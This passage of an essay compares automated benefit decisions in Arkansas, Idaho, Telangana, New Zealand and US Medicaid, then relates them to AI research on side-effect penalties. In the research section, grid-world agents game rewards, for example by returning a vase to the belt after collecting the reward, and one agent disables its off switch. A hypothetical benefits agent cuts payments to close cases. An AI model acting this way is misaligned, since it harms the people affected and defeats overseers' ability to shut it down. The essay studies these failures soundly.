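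The ban also hurt applicants, because the department stopped admitting new people, saying it had no other approved way to award hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by October almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for a reassessment that might have raised their hours. Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to setting the hours, but a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the newspaper reported. Existing recipients kept their care while applicants waited, much as Justice Black had feared in *Goldberg*. The state could have avoided this by getting approval for a fallback method before it gave up the old one.

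### A change of model as a mass withdrawal

Most withdrawals rest on a claim that the facts about a person have changed. HMRC, for example, stopped paying parents because it thought they had moved abroad. Arkansas instead changed the method it used to calculate hours of care, and Ledgerwood's hours fell although the facts the agency had about her were the same.

Asking the recipient first helps less in such a case. Ledgerwood could have confirmed every answer on the nurse's form and still lost 24 hours a week. A hearing can help if the officer is free to decide that 32 hours are too few for Ledgerwood's needs, but everyone affected by the change would have to win back their hours separately. An agency can identify the cuts in advance by running the old and new methods on the same files and examining every case in which the award would fall.

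The medical improvement standard for US disability benefits would have prevented Ledgerwood's cut, but it would also have preserved any mistakes the nurses had made in recipients' favour. It would have cost money too. In Legal Aid's hypothetical example, a state that made the increases but not the cuts would add 86 hours for every 100 recipients instead of saving the 196 it had expected.

After losing the data behind its new formula, Arkansas could hardly show that the formula was better than the old method. That was a strong reason to leave existing awards alone until the state had something more reliable. A gradual reduction would be a reasonable compromise if the new method were clearly better.

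Idaho's formula failed in court because of faults in the tool itself. From 2011 the state used it to set annual care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and some fell by as much as 42%. According to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover more than 4,000 people. In 2016 a federal judge found that Idaho had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative dataset and that copying scores between forms made human error very likely. The state also knew the tool needed updating every year but failed to do it, and it never audited whether the budgets met people's needs.

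Brown and colleagues report that the flaws in Idaho's system made it unconstitutional. A better notice would not have fixed them. A budget based on bad data is just as wrong for a new applicant as for a current recipient, so the Idaho findings are a reason to fix the tool for both.

### Appeals that did not stop the cut

In January 2019 Arkansas replaced the 23 groups with a new assessment called ARIA. Nurses from a private company asked the questions, an algorithm sorted people into tiers, and the state then drew up a care plan. By April about 30 people had told Legal Aid that the state had removed them from the programme altogether, because the new tool rated their needs as either too great or not great enough.

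Jacqueline Dearmore alleged that her care fell from 143 hours a month to 103 in December 2019, even though she had appealed within Medicaid's ten-day limit for keeping services and ticked a box asking for them to continue. She said the state restored her hours in March 2020, after she sued (*Elder v. Putnam*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021).

She and two other recipients also alleged that the state's computer setup was partly at fault. The system cut services by the tenth day after the notice went out unless staff in several divisions entered information to stop it, which took at least three working days. The recipients said that for almost two years, the division for older adults had nobody assigned to check whether appeals had arrived in time. If this is right, the software ended services by default, even though the law required them to continue during an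 appeal unless someone decided otherwise.

The state settled in 2023 for $460,000. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) reported that the state agreed to assume anyone who appeals in time wants to keep their services unless they opt out. That helps people who overlook the box on the form, but it would not have helped Dearmore, who had ticked it, unless the state also changed what its computers did on the tenth day. The state must also tell Legal Aid how many timely appeals it receives, and Legal Aid's lawyers can then look for people who lost care anyway.

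### How Samagra Vedika linked people to cars

A family with a food security card in Telangana can buy rice for a small fraction of the market price. To qualify, the family must have an annual income below 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no family member may have a regular job. Officials used to check this through documents and home visits. In 2016 the state also began giving officials Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident.

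The databases record names and addresses differently, so the software has to work out which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps of this technique, called entity resolution. The software first cleans up the records and discards pairs that clearly don't match. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each remaining pair is to belong to the same person, and the software groups the records it classifies as matches. Amnesty tried to audit Samagra Vedika but could not get access to it, so its exact workings are unknown.

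The software uses machine learning to link cars to families, and a fixed rule then makes any family linked to a car ineligible. Lowering the score required to accept a match would catch more real car owners, but also more people who merely share part of a name with one.

The state cancelled the food card of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, in 2016. She applied for a new one, but officials left her application undecided for four years and then rejected it in 2021 because the system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She found the car's real owner and officials admitted the mistake, but then told her that her family's income was too high, which was also untrue. Her story is in Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), which republishes an investigation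 for Al Jazeera.

Officials could overrule the software only if they gave reasons and evidence. As with the Australian jobseeker penalties, officials provided little protection because agreeing with the software was much easier.

### What the Supreme Court ordered and what the checks found

From 2014 to 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, both without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of this, because the count starts two years before the state introduced the system.

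S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, about 1.9 million according to the petition. The court also told the state to consider complaints from former card holders without undue delay. At the hearing the judges said the state could not cancel cards before verifying the facts, as Chowdhury reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022).

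By July 2022 Telangana had received 491,899 requests for a check and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. That is slightly more families than HMRC wrongly suspended. The Telangana families had often gone without subsidised food for years, while most of HMRC's got their money back within months.

The checks established that 15,471 cards had been wrongly cancelled, 7.5% of the cases checked. The reporters treat 7.5% as a minimum for all cancellations, but the checks covered only people who asked for one and got an answer, about 11% of those who had lost a card. The share among everyone else could be lower, because people who ask are more likely to think they qualify. It could also be higher, because a poor family that had moved away or never learned why it lost its card might not ask. If 7.5% held for all 1.9 million cancelled cards, about 143,000 were wrongly cancelled.

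The state had earlier said that the software attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. Five percent of 1.86 million cancellations would be 93,000 families. In The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of information technology, said that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one genuine applicant who was excluded. By then, state staff had approved thousands of families whose cards the state had cancelled.

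### Whether recipients got a better remedy

The Supreme Court's order covered people whose cards the state had cancelled but did not mention rejected applicants. Yet the petition included at least one, Maher Bee. She applied for a card in 2018, and the state turned her down in 2021 because it believed her family had a four-wheeled vehicle. They had none, and polio had left her husband unable to drive. She suffered the same kind of error as Bismillah Bee, and both families had to buy their rice elsewhere.

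It made some sense to check cancelled cards first because officials had already found these families eligible, often after a home visit, and the families had planned their spending around cheap rice. But that does not justify leaving out the refused applicants. The state had given them no notice either, and adding all 142,086 rejections would have increased the number of checks by less than a tenth.

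The order seems mainly to reflect Masood's complaint, which was about the cancellation of 1.9 million cards without a hearing. Existing recipients also find it easier to see that something has gone wrong than new applicants do. Ledgerwood knew that he used to get 56 hours, while a newcomer given 32 would not know what a nurse would have decided. So the lawsuits in Arkansas came from people who had lost care, as Zamir would expect.

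The better remedy in Telangana did little for some of the people entitled to it. The News Minute reported, citing a lawyer in the case, that people who lost their cards had to apply for new ones. They became applicants at a time when the state was issuing hardly any new cards. In November 2023 the state's High Court declared Maher Bee eligible, but she would have to wait until the state next issued cards. Two months later Bismillah Bee was still waiting too, and the state was inviting new applications that the same software would screen. The state eventually issued more than 560,000 cards, which a minister described as the end of an 11-year wait, according to The South First.

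Arkansas recipients could ask to keep their old hours during a dispute, which applicants cannot do. That is a good reason to treat recipients and applicants differently during a dispute, but not to correct a faulty record or formula only for recipients.

### The applicants nobody checked

Telangana cancelled about 13 cards for every application it rejected, but this doesn't show that the system was harder on recipients than on applicants. The published figures omit the number of people who applied, so nobody can calculate the share it refused. They also leave out people who gave up or were still waiting for an answer, as Bismillah Bee was for four years. The two groups also overlap, because some applicants had lost a card earlier.

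Nobody rechecked the rejected applications either, so there is no error rate for applicants to compare with the 7.5% for recipients. It is therefore impossible to know which group the software got wrong more often, or whether requiring better evidence before cancelling a card would have spared more families than requiring it before refusing one. Arkansas has the same gap, because people who joined ARChoices in 2016 had no earlier hours to compare and so can't appear among the 47% who lost hours or the 43% who gained them.

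Telangana could have cheaply estimated how many families with cancelled cards and how many refused applicants were eligible by visiting 1,000 randomly chosen families from each group. If 75 of the 1,000 families with cancelled cards had been eligible, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 9%. Comparing this with the same estimate for refused applicants would show whether they needed the court's help just as much.

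## Automation that may approve but not refuse: benefit renewals in New Zealand and the United States

Officials in Telangana had to give reasons for overruling the software but not for agreeing with it. Some agencies instead restrict their software, which can approve a claim or renewal by itself but can't refuse one. If the software doesn't approve a case, an official decides it or the agency asks the person for more information.

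Software that can only approve may wrongly grant or continue a benefit, but it can't wrongly refuse or withdraw one. This restriction protects applicants as much as recipients, whereas the right to keep a payment during an appeal helps only people who are already being paid.

Social Security Scotland automates decisions only when the outcome is favourable, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. When a parent applies for the Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the criteria and makes the award if she meets them. Otherwise a case worker takes over. A 2023 version of the page, Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making*, describes a weaker safeguard for winter heating payments. The computer looked for eligible people before they applied. If someone's records did not meet the criteria, it made no award, and a case worker looked at the case only if the person applied.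 Someone with an outdated record could therefore miss the payment without being refused it.

### How New Zealand renews Jobseeker Support

In July 2025 New Zealand began requiring people on Jobseeker Support, its main unemployment benefit, to reapply every 26 weeks instead of every 52. RNZ reported that this would in effect double the work of processing reapplications, and that the Ministry of Social Development planned to automate some of it.

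The software follows fixed rules. According to Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications*, a page from the ministry's benefits service, it renews a benefit only if the recipient:

- has no partner
- confirmed her circumstances in the 13 weeks before the benefit expires, and nothing has changed
- submitted the online form before the expiry date
- attended a work seminar after submitting the form, or dealt with staff about work in those 13 weeks.

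Staff handle every other reapplication, so a recipient with a partner always has to wait for a staff member, even if her circumstances haven't changed. The ministry said in April 2025 that the automated process would not decline a renewal, and Work and Income says the same.

The promise does not appear in the ministry's standard for automated decisions, whose latest version is in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). Before automating a decision, the ministry must check, as far as possible, that the process "will not deny clients their correct entitlement". This requires accuracy, but would allow an automated refusal that the ministry expected to be right. If someone challenges an automated decision, a person must review it.

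The law doesn't contain the promise either. The section on automation in the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* (2026) does not limit the software to approvals. Parliament passed the bill under urgency at the end of May 2026, and it lets the ministry automate "any decision" under the legislation it administers, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported. CCS Disability Action, a disability organisation, objects in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) that the ministry can rewrite its standard without going to Parliament. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission first, but it doesn't need their agreement. The ministry could therefore drop its practice of letting software approve renewals but not refuse them.

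### Automatic suspension when nobody replies

The ministry already lets software stop other benefits. In March 2026 it began yearly checks that will cover about 330,000 people. Another New Zealand Gazette *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, describes how these checks work for two benefits paid to people raising children whose parents can't. The software continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if she doesn't respond by the deadline. Under the Act, the ministry must give at least 20 working days' notice before the deadline, and must cancel most benefits after eight more weeks without the required information.

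The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* shows that the ministry was already suspending and cancelling some benefits automatically when people did not complete a review. The ministry's assurance about Jobseeker Support did not cover all of its automation.

The 2026 Act protects people who answer. If the ministry finds no relevant change since the benefit began or was last reviewed, it must generally leave the benefit and its rate unchanged. This rule is much like the American medical improvement standard.

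The Act also changed what happens when a recipient's child turns 18. The ministry used to ask whether the child was still in education and financially dependent. If the parent did not reply, it kept the child in the parent's benefit until the end of the year. Now, according to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, it will automatically remove the child. The old default could pay for children who had left school. Because the new one is also applied without confirming the child's status, it could cut payments for children who are still in school.

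Automatic suspension can also spread a mistake in the law. In 2026 the software stopped winter heating money for 16,270 people on state or veterans' pensions who had not completed a check in time. The ministry had meant to exempt them, but the exemption was missing from the legislation. An employee questioned the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began, but senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Staff who raised the problem between those dates were told that the system was working in line with the law.

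### Renewing Medicaid from existing data

US states must try to renew Medicaid cover without asking the recipient for anything. The rule, 42 CFR 435.916, appears in CustomsMobile's *Periodic renewal of Medicaid eligibility*. For most children, parents and other adults under 65, a renewal works as follows:

1. The state checks the person's file and the databases available to it. If reliable information shows that she still qualifies, it renews her cover and tells her why. She has to respond only if something in the notice is wrong.
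2. If the information isn't sufficient, the state sends her a partly completed form and gives her at least 30 days to return it. It can't require an interview in person.
3. Before finding her ineligible, the state must consider whether she qualifies for Medicaid on any other ground.
4. If her cover ends because she did not return the form, she has 90 days to send it in and have her case reconsidered without a new application.

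For people who qualify through age or disability, the state must still try the first step, but the procedures for the form and the 90-day reconsideration are optional (the state "may" adopt them). Some of the people most likely to need help with paperwork therefore have weaker guarantees.

Renewing from electronic data has kept more eligible people enrolled and reduced paperwork, according to the Federal Register (2024). But whether people who don't reply keep their cover then depends on the quality of the state's records. A woman who never opens her post will keep her cover if the state can see her wages, but may lose it if she earns the same amount cleaning houses for cash. HMRC's payroll check had a similar limitation, because it could not clear self-employed parents.

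### The 2023 fault that dropped eligible children

During the COVID-19 emergency, Congress gave states extra money to keep people on Medicaid. States resumed full checks in April 2023, and many used software that judged the eligibility of whole families together. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* attributes the problem to a programming error. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about it on 30 August.

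The error mattered because children usually qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. Suppose a mother earns too much for her own cover but not for her son's, and the state's database shows her wages. The state should renew the son automatically and send a form only about the mother. Because the faulty software could not renew them both, it sent a form about both. If the mother did not return it, perhaps because she knew she earned too much to qualify herself, her son lost his cover even though the state had the evidence that he qualified.

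By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the fault. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that nearly 500,000 children and other people would regain their cover, and that the affected states had paused terminations over missing paperwork for people affected by the fault. GAO's *Medicaid* (2024) later reported that more than 400,000 eligible people had lost cover. PBS reported that some states expected to repair their software within the month, while others needed several months.

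The child lost his cover because the software failed to approve him and a form then went unanswered. This could happen without the software finding any child ineligible. An agency that limits software to approvals therefore still needs to measure how many eligible people the software fails to approve, for example by having staff check a random sample of the cases it does not approve.

### Twice as many renewals from 2027

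Congress passed a law in 2025 that will make Medicaid renewals harder to automate for the low-income adults under 65 whom many states began covering after 2014. The renewal regulation still sets a 12-month interval, but the new law requires these adults to renew every six months, starting with renewals due from the end of 2026. By January 2027 most of them must also work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or show that they are exempt.

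States must use existing data, where they can, to check whether a recipient meets the requirement. Payroll records can confirm that she earned enough, but they don't show whether she volunteers at a food bank or is too ill to work. If a state can't confirm that she meets the requirement, it must give her 30 days to prove that she does or that she is exempt. She stays covered during those 30 days.

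More frequent renewals increase the chance of losing cover by accident. Suppose an eligible woman has a 5% chance of losing it at each renewal because a letter goes astray or she misses a deadline. Her chance of losing cover within two years is about 10% with one renewal a year and about 19% with two. To keep her overall risk the same after moving to two renewals a year, the state would have to roughly halve the risk at each one.

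States hope AI will help with the extra work. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, some are introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking food assistance eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. These uses carry different risks, because a chatbot's wrong answer may discourage an eligible person from applying, which would leave her with no decision to appeal.

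Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should try such systems in small counties first and watch for sharp falls in eligibility. In 2023 a fall would have been hard to interpret, because states expected millions of people to lose Medicaid anyway. GAO reports that about 27 million people lost coverage in 89 million completed checks. A state could learn more by comparing the software's results with experienced staff's decisions on the same files.

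### When a benefit ends by default

Limiting software to approvals protects a recipient only if her payment continues until a person decides otherwise. None of these renewal systems guarantees that.

| | If the software can approve | If it can't | If the person doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker Support reapplication | It renews the benefit | Staff decide | The benefit expires |
| New Zealand's yearly checks | It continues the benefit | Staff decide | Software suspends the benefit, and most benefits end after eight more weeks |
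| Medicaid renewal | The state renews cover without a form | The state sends a form | Cover ends, usually with 90 days to return the form |

Suppose a man on Jobseeker Support misses the letter about his reapplication, and his sister, who gets a benefit for raising their nephew, misses the letter about her yearly check. His benefit expires after 26 weeks, and the software suspends hers. Both lose money they were living on, but the ministry records only her loss as a withdrawal. A rule requiring a person to approve every withdrawal would therefore help her but not him.

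Without expiry dates, an agency may keep paying people who have moved away, as HMRC did. But a missing reply is weak evidence when messages don't arrive. During New Zealand's 2026 checks, a fault stopped some of the emails telling people they had new correspondence from the ministry. An agency could reduce the harm by trying a second way to reach people, such as a phone call, and continuing payment for a few more weeks before an award lapses.

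### Laws that treat approvals and refusals alike

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk benefit systems, including human oversight, cover both grants and withdrawals. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. The Act may not cover software like New Zealand's, since its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, whether the system uses simple rules or machine learning. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, as Germany has for social benefits. The article does not distinguish favourable decisions from unfavourable ones, though the EU's parallel directive for police refers to an "adverse legal effect". Lawmakers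 can write an approve-only rule, as Germany's data protection act does by letting insurers automate decisions that grant a customer's request.

The first part of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, *Decisions and Appeals*, lets a computer make any decision that a minister's officials could make under the benefit laws it lists. The US health department's non-binding advice to states (HHS, 2024) presumed that AI affected people's rights whether an agency used it to renew benefits or to end them.

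The software that dropped children from Medicaid failed at approving them, which is a good reason to test approvals as carefully as refusals. But requiring an official to confirm every approval would slow payments to people who plainly qualify. A law could require tests of both, but require an official's review only for cases that might end in a refusal or a withdrawal.

### The people left for an official

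Canada's immigration department has used an approve-only system for some visitor visas since 2018, starting with online applications from China and India. The department used machine learning to derive rules from officers' past decisions, and experienced officers wrote others. The software sorts applications by complexity. For the most routine, it automatically accepts that the applicant meets the conditions for a visit, and an officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record. Officers decide the rest, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

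Because the Canadian rules come partly from past decisions, they can repeat past preferences. If officers used to approve one group more readily than another, the software may approve that group faster and leave equally qualified people from the other group waiting. The New Zealand renewal rules avoid this particular problem because they aren't based on earlier cases.

Sorting can also influence the officials who handle the remaining cases. Simon McCallum, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, told RNZ that staff who see only the cases a computer has passed on may come to think of those people as "problematic". Edmund Lai, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, saw no problem with automating routine renewals if people re-examined the others. An agency could test McCallum's concern by giving officials some unmarked files that the software would have approved,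 mixed in with the rest. If officials rejected many of these, a second review could show whether they had become too suspicious or the software was too lenient.

In principle, quick approvals for easy cases should shorten the queue for everyone else, despite the objection that they leave those people waiting. More than 900,000 New Zealanders receive the winter heating payment, and the ministry estimated that granting it by hand would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. Those staff would not be available for people with complicated claims.

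But an agency that expects software to handle most cases may keep too few staff for the others, as happened with New Zealand's yearly checks. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, which left staff with roughly 2.4 times as many of these replies to assess. Fewer people used the online form than expected. Replies piled up, and because staff had not yet processed them, the ministry suspended payments to people who had replied.

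The backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits, whose back payments averaged NZ$390, and 11,990 people receiving supplementary help, whose back payments averaged NZ$140. Some people were in both groups, and some got their benefit back before the next payment was due. The ministry had to check 51,000 files individually to find the people it had suspended this way. It apologised and cleared the backlog in mid-August.

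The suspensions happened because the ministry let the deadline pass while replies sat unread. Automatic approvals did not cause them, and they shortened the queue. The ministry could have prevented most of the harm by recording each reply when it arrived and continuing the payment until someone had read it. That would have meant paying some ineligible people for a few extra weeks.

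## Penalties in AI research that count losses but not gains

New Zealand's ministry set one limit on its Jobseeker software, that it must not refuse a renewal. AI researchers have looked for something more general, a penalty that would discourage an agent from doing damage that nobody thought to list. An agent here is software that chooses a series of actions, often to maximize a numerical reward. One of the best-known penalties counts only what an action takes away, not what it adds.

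### Damage that nobody mentioned

If designers reward an agent only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will knock the vase over. Its reward doesn't mention vases. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the reward at every step:

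total reward = task reward − weight × distance from a baseline

The penalty's weight lets an agent do damage that the task requires. An agent that has to make an omelette will break eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a second or two.

A benefits agent could go wrong in the same way. If an office rewarded it only for closing cases within a month, it could earn a high reward by stopping payments to everyone whose paperwork was incomplete.

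### Two ways to measure the distance

The measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed is called relative reachability. For any possible situation s, R(x → s) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how easily the agent can get from situation x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, R shrinks with every step the agent needs. In the undiscounted version, only whether the agent can get there matters. With N possible situations, the penalty is:

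penalty = (1/N) × the sum over all s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

If a situation has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, the difference is positive and adds to the penalty. If it has become easier to reach, the difference is negative and "max" replaces it with zero. Gains therefore neither add to the penalty nor cancel out losses.

Averaging over many situations makes the penalty grow with the damage. Some earlier methods penalized the agent based only on whether it could get back to the baseline. Under those methods, an agent that breaks one of a hundred vases incurs the full penalty and then has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

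*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty that counts gains as well as losses. The method takes a set of goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. It then adds up the absolute differences, so an increase in the agent's ability to achieve a goal adds as much to the penalty as an equal decrease.

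An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, because it can't do much once someone has shut it down. A penalty that counts only losses of ability would not discourage this, because disabling the switch is a gain.

### One payment stopped and one started

Ana receives $300 a month. If the agent stops her payment, her file closes and the agent can't reopen it. Ben has applied for the same benefit, and his application closes today unless the agent approves it. The agent can start his payment and still stop it later.

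Each person can be either paid or unpaid. The table uses undiscounted reachability and compares each action with doing nothing. For the rule that counts all changes, the two goals are to have the person paid and to have the person unpaid, and the penalty is the average change.

| Action | Within reach if the agent does nothing | Within reach after the action | Penalty counting losses only | Penalty counting all changes |
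|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Ana's payment | Paid or unpaid | Unpaid only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start Ben's payment | Unpaid only | Paid or unpaid | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the losses-only rule, the agent needs a stronger reason to stop Ana's payment than to start Ben's, as supporters of a stricter standard for withdrawals would want. Under the other rule, it needs an equally strong reason for either change, so in doubtful cases it will tend to make neither. Bostrom and Ord designed their test to expose this preference for the status quo.

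However, the asymmetry depends on what the agent can undo. If the agent could restart Ana's payment, and Ben's application stayed open, the undiscounted penalty would be zero for both actions. With a discount of 0.9 per step, it would be 0.05 for both, because each action puts the previous situation one step away. If Ben's application stayed open but his payment could never be stopped once started, the penalty for starting it would be 0.5, the same as for stopping Ana's payment when it can't be restarted.

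Relative reachability therefore protects the agent's options, and it protects a payment only when stopping the payment removes one of those options. The last case also resembles Justice Black's prediction in *Goldberg* that agencies would hesitate to start payments they could not easily stop.

### Choosing what to compare with

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each can go wrong in its own way.

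The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so agents using either penalty took the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, designers rewarded the agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

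Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that moves a vase incurs the penalty only once and gains nothing by putting it back.

Suppose an award runs until 30 June and can't be revived afterwards. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that starts work in March is penalised when the award ends, so it has a reason to renew everyone's award, even for people who have moved abroad. Under either inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalised for letting the award lapse, because the award would have ended even if the agent had done nothing, but it would be penalised for stopping the payment in May.

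A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), defends this treatment of defaults on the grounds that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but these are not side effects because the agent does not cause them. That makes sense for a stranger's sushi, but is much less convincing when an agency has set the expiry date and put the agent in charge of renewals. The agent could then let eligible people's benefits end by default without penalty.

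Designers can avoid this by choosing another default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is not always safe, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. For benefits, the default could be to keep paying until someone finds the recipient ineligible, which is the Medicaid rule. A lapse would then count as a loss, but it would not if the default followed SNAP, where benefits end with the certification period. Another possible default is to refer every decision to a person. Kosoy suggested a baseline of this kind in 2021, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

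The stepwise baseline also has a problem with delayed effects. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

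A letter that starts a ten-day countdown to a cutoff works the same way. Once the agent sends it, the cutoff will happen unless someone acts. An agent using the stepwise baseline would have no reason to stop the countdown when the recipient appeals, which is roughly what Jacqueline Dearmore said happened to her in Arkansas. An agent using the ordinary inaction baseline would compare the cutoff with a world in which it never sent the letter, so it would have a reason to stop the countdown.

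### Results from small grid worlds

In the early experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in grids of a few squares, for 10,000 rounds per grid, and repeated every test 20 times. With the stepwise baseline, agents trained with either penalty avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three main grids.

Turner and colleagues tested their full method on five grids against a version that ignored gains but was otherwise identical. The losses-only version did as well as the full one in four grids but failed the fifth, where it disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same failure with the inaction baseline, though they warned that penalising gains can discourage useful changes.

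In these grids, a penalty that ignored gains caused harm only when the agent gained protection from being shut down. This suggests that the penalty for an agent that manages benefits could count only losses in people's payments, but both gains and losses in the agent's own powers.

Exact relative reachability is also too slow for larger problems, because it compares every situation with every other. An office with only 20 people, each either paid or unpaid, has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible situations. Attainable utility preservation scales better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects, even though the penalty used only one random goal.

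### The present state as evidence

All of these penalties rest on the assumption that the existing state of the world is worth keeping. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) supports this assumption by arguing that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in it is still intact, she probably took care to avoid it. The paper's algorithm simulates what Alice would have done under different preferences and chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely.

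The method worked in four of five small test worlds. In one of them, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, so the agent fetched the next battery. Under relative reachability, using the battery counted as a side effect, so the agent let the train stop unless the designers had included the train in the reward. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated physics, where an agent learned a skill from a single snapshot.

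The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase had survived because she never went near it, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. (The agent did avoid the vase when the algorithm treated Alice's starting point as unknown.) Likewise, if a payment has continued only because nobody reviewed it, as can happen with Child Benefit, its continuation is weak evidence that the person still qualifies.

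This kind of inference could also work against applicants. In another test, Alice had put two apples in a basket. If the algorithm wrongly assumed that she'd had a very long time to pick them, it concluded that she didn't care much about apples. An agent that found the backlog of home care applications in Arkansas might likewise wrongly infer that the state did not want to approve them.

### Who is entitled to the money

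Relative reachability doesn't account for entitlement. The penalty for stopping Ana's payment is 0.5 whether she qualifies or moved to Spain two years ago. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem at a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the weight of the waste. The agent might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Making either penalty larger or smaller doesn't help, because the formulas don't include whether Ana qualifies or whether the waste is poisonous.

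Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure losses to a person's welfare instead. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients and the first harms nobody. The harm to a person is:

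harm = max(welfare under a default action − actual welfare, 0)

The agent then maximises welfare minus expected harm multiplied by a "harm aversion" weight. A weight of 1 makes each loss count twice as much as an equal gain. This is like a loss-aversion lambda of 2, except that the designer chooses the weight.

The result again depends on the default. If the default is to leave things as they are, stopping Ana's payment harms her by $300 a month, and refusing Ben does him no harm even if he qualifies. But Richens and colleagues also allow the default to be an accepted standard, such as normal medical practice when judging a negligent doctor. If the default is the correct decision under the benefit rules, wrongly refusing Ben and wrongly stopping Ana's payment each do $300 of harm a month, and stopping a payment Ana isn't entitled to does none. This comparison is fairer, but the agent would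 first have to estimate who qualifies.

### Newer penalties and tests of language-model agents

Researchers still use both kinds of penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes only. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count changes in both directions. They use scores from several overseers to compare each proposed action with a cautious fallback.

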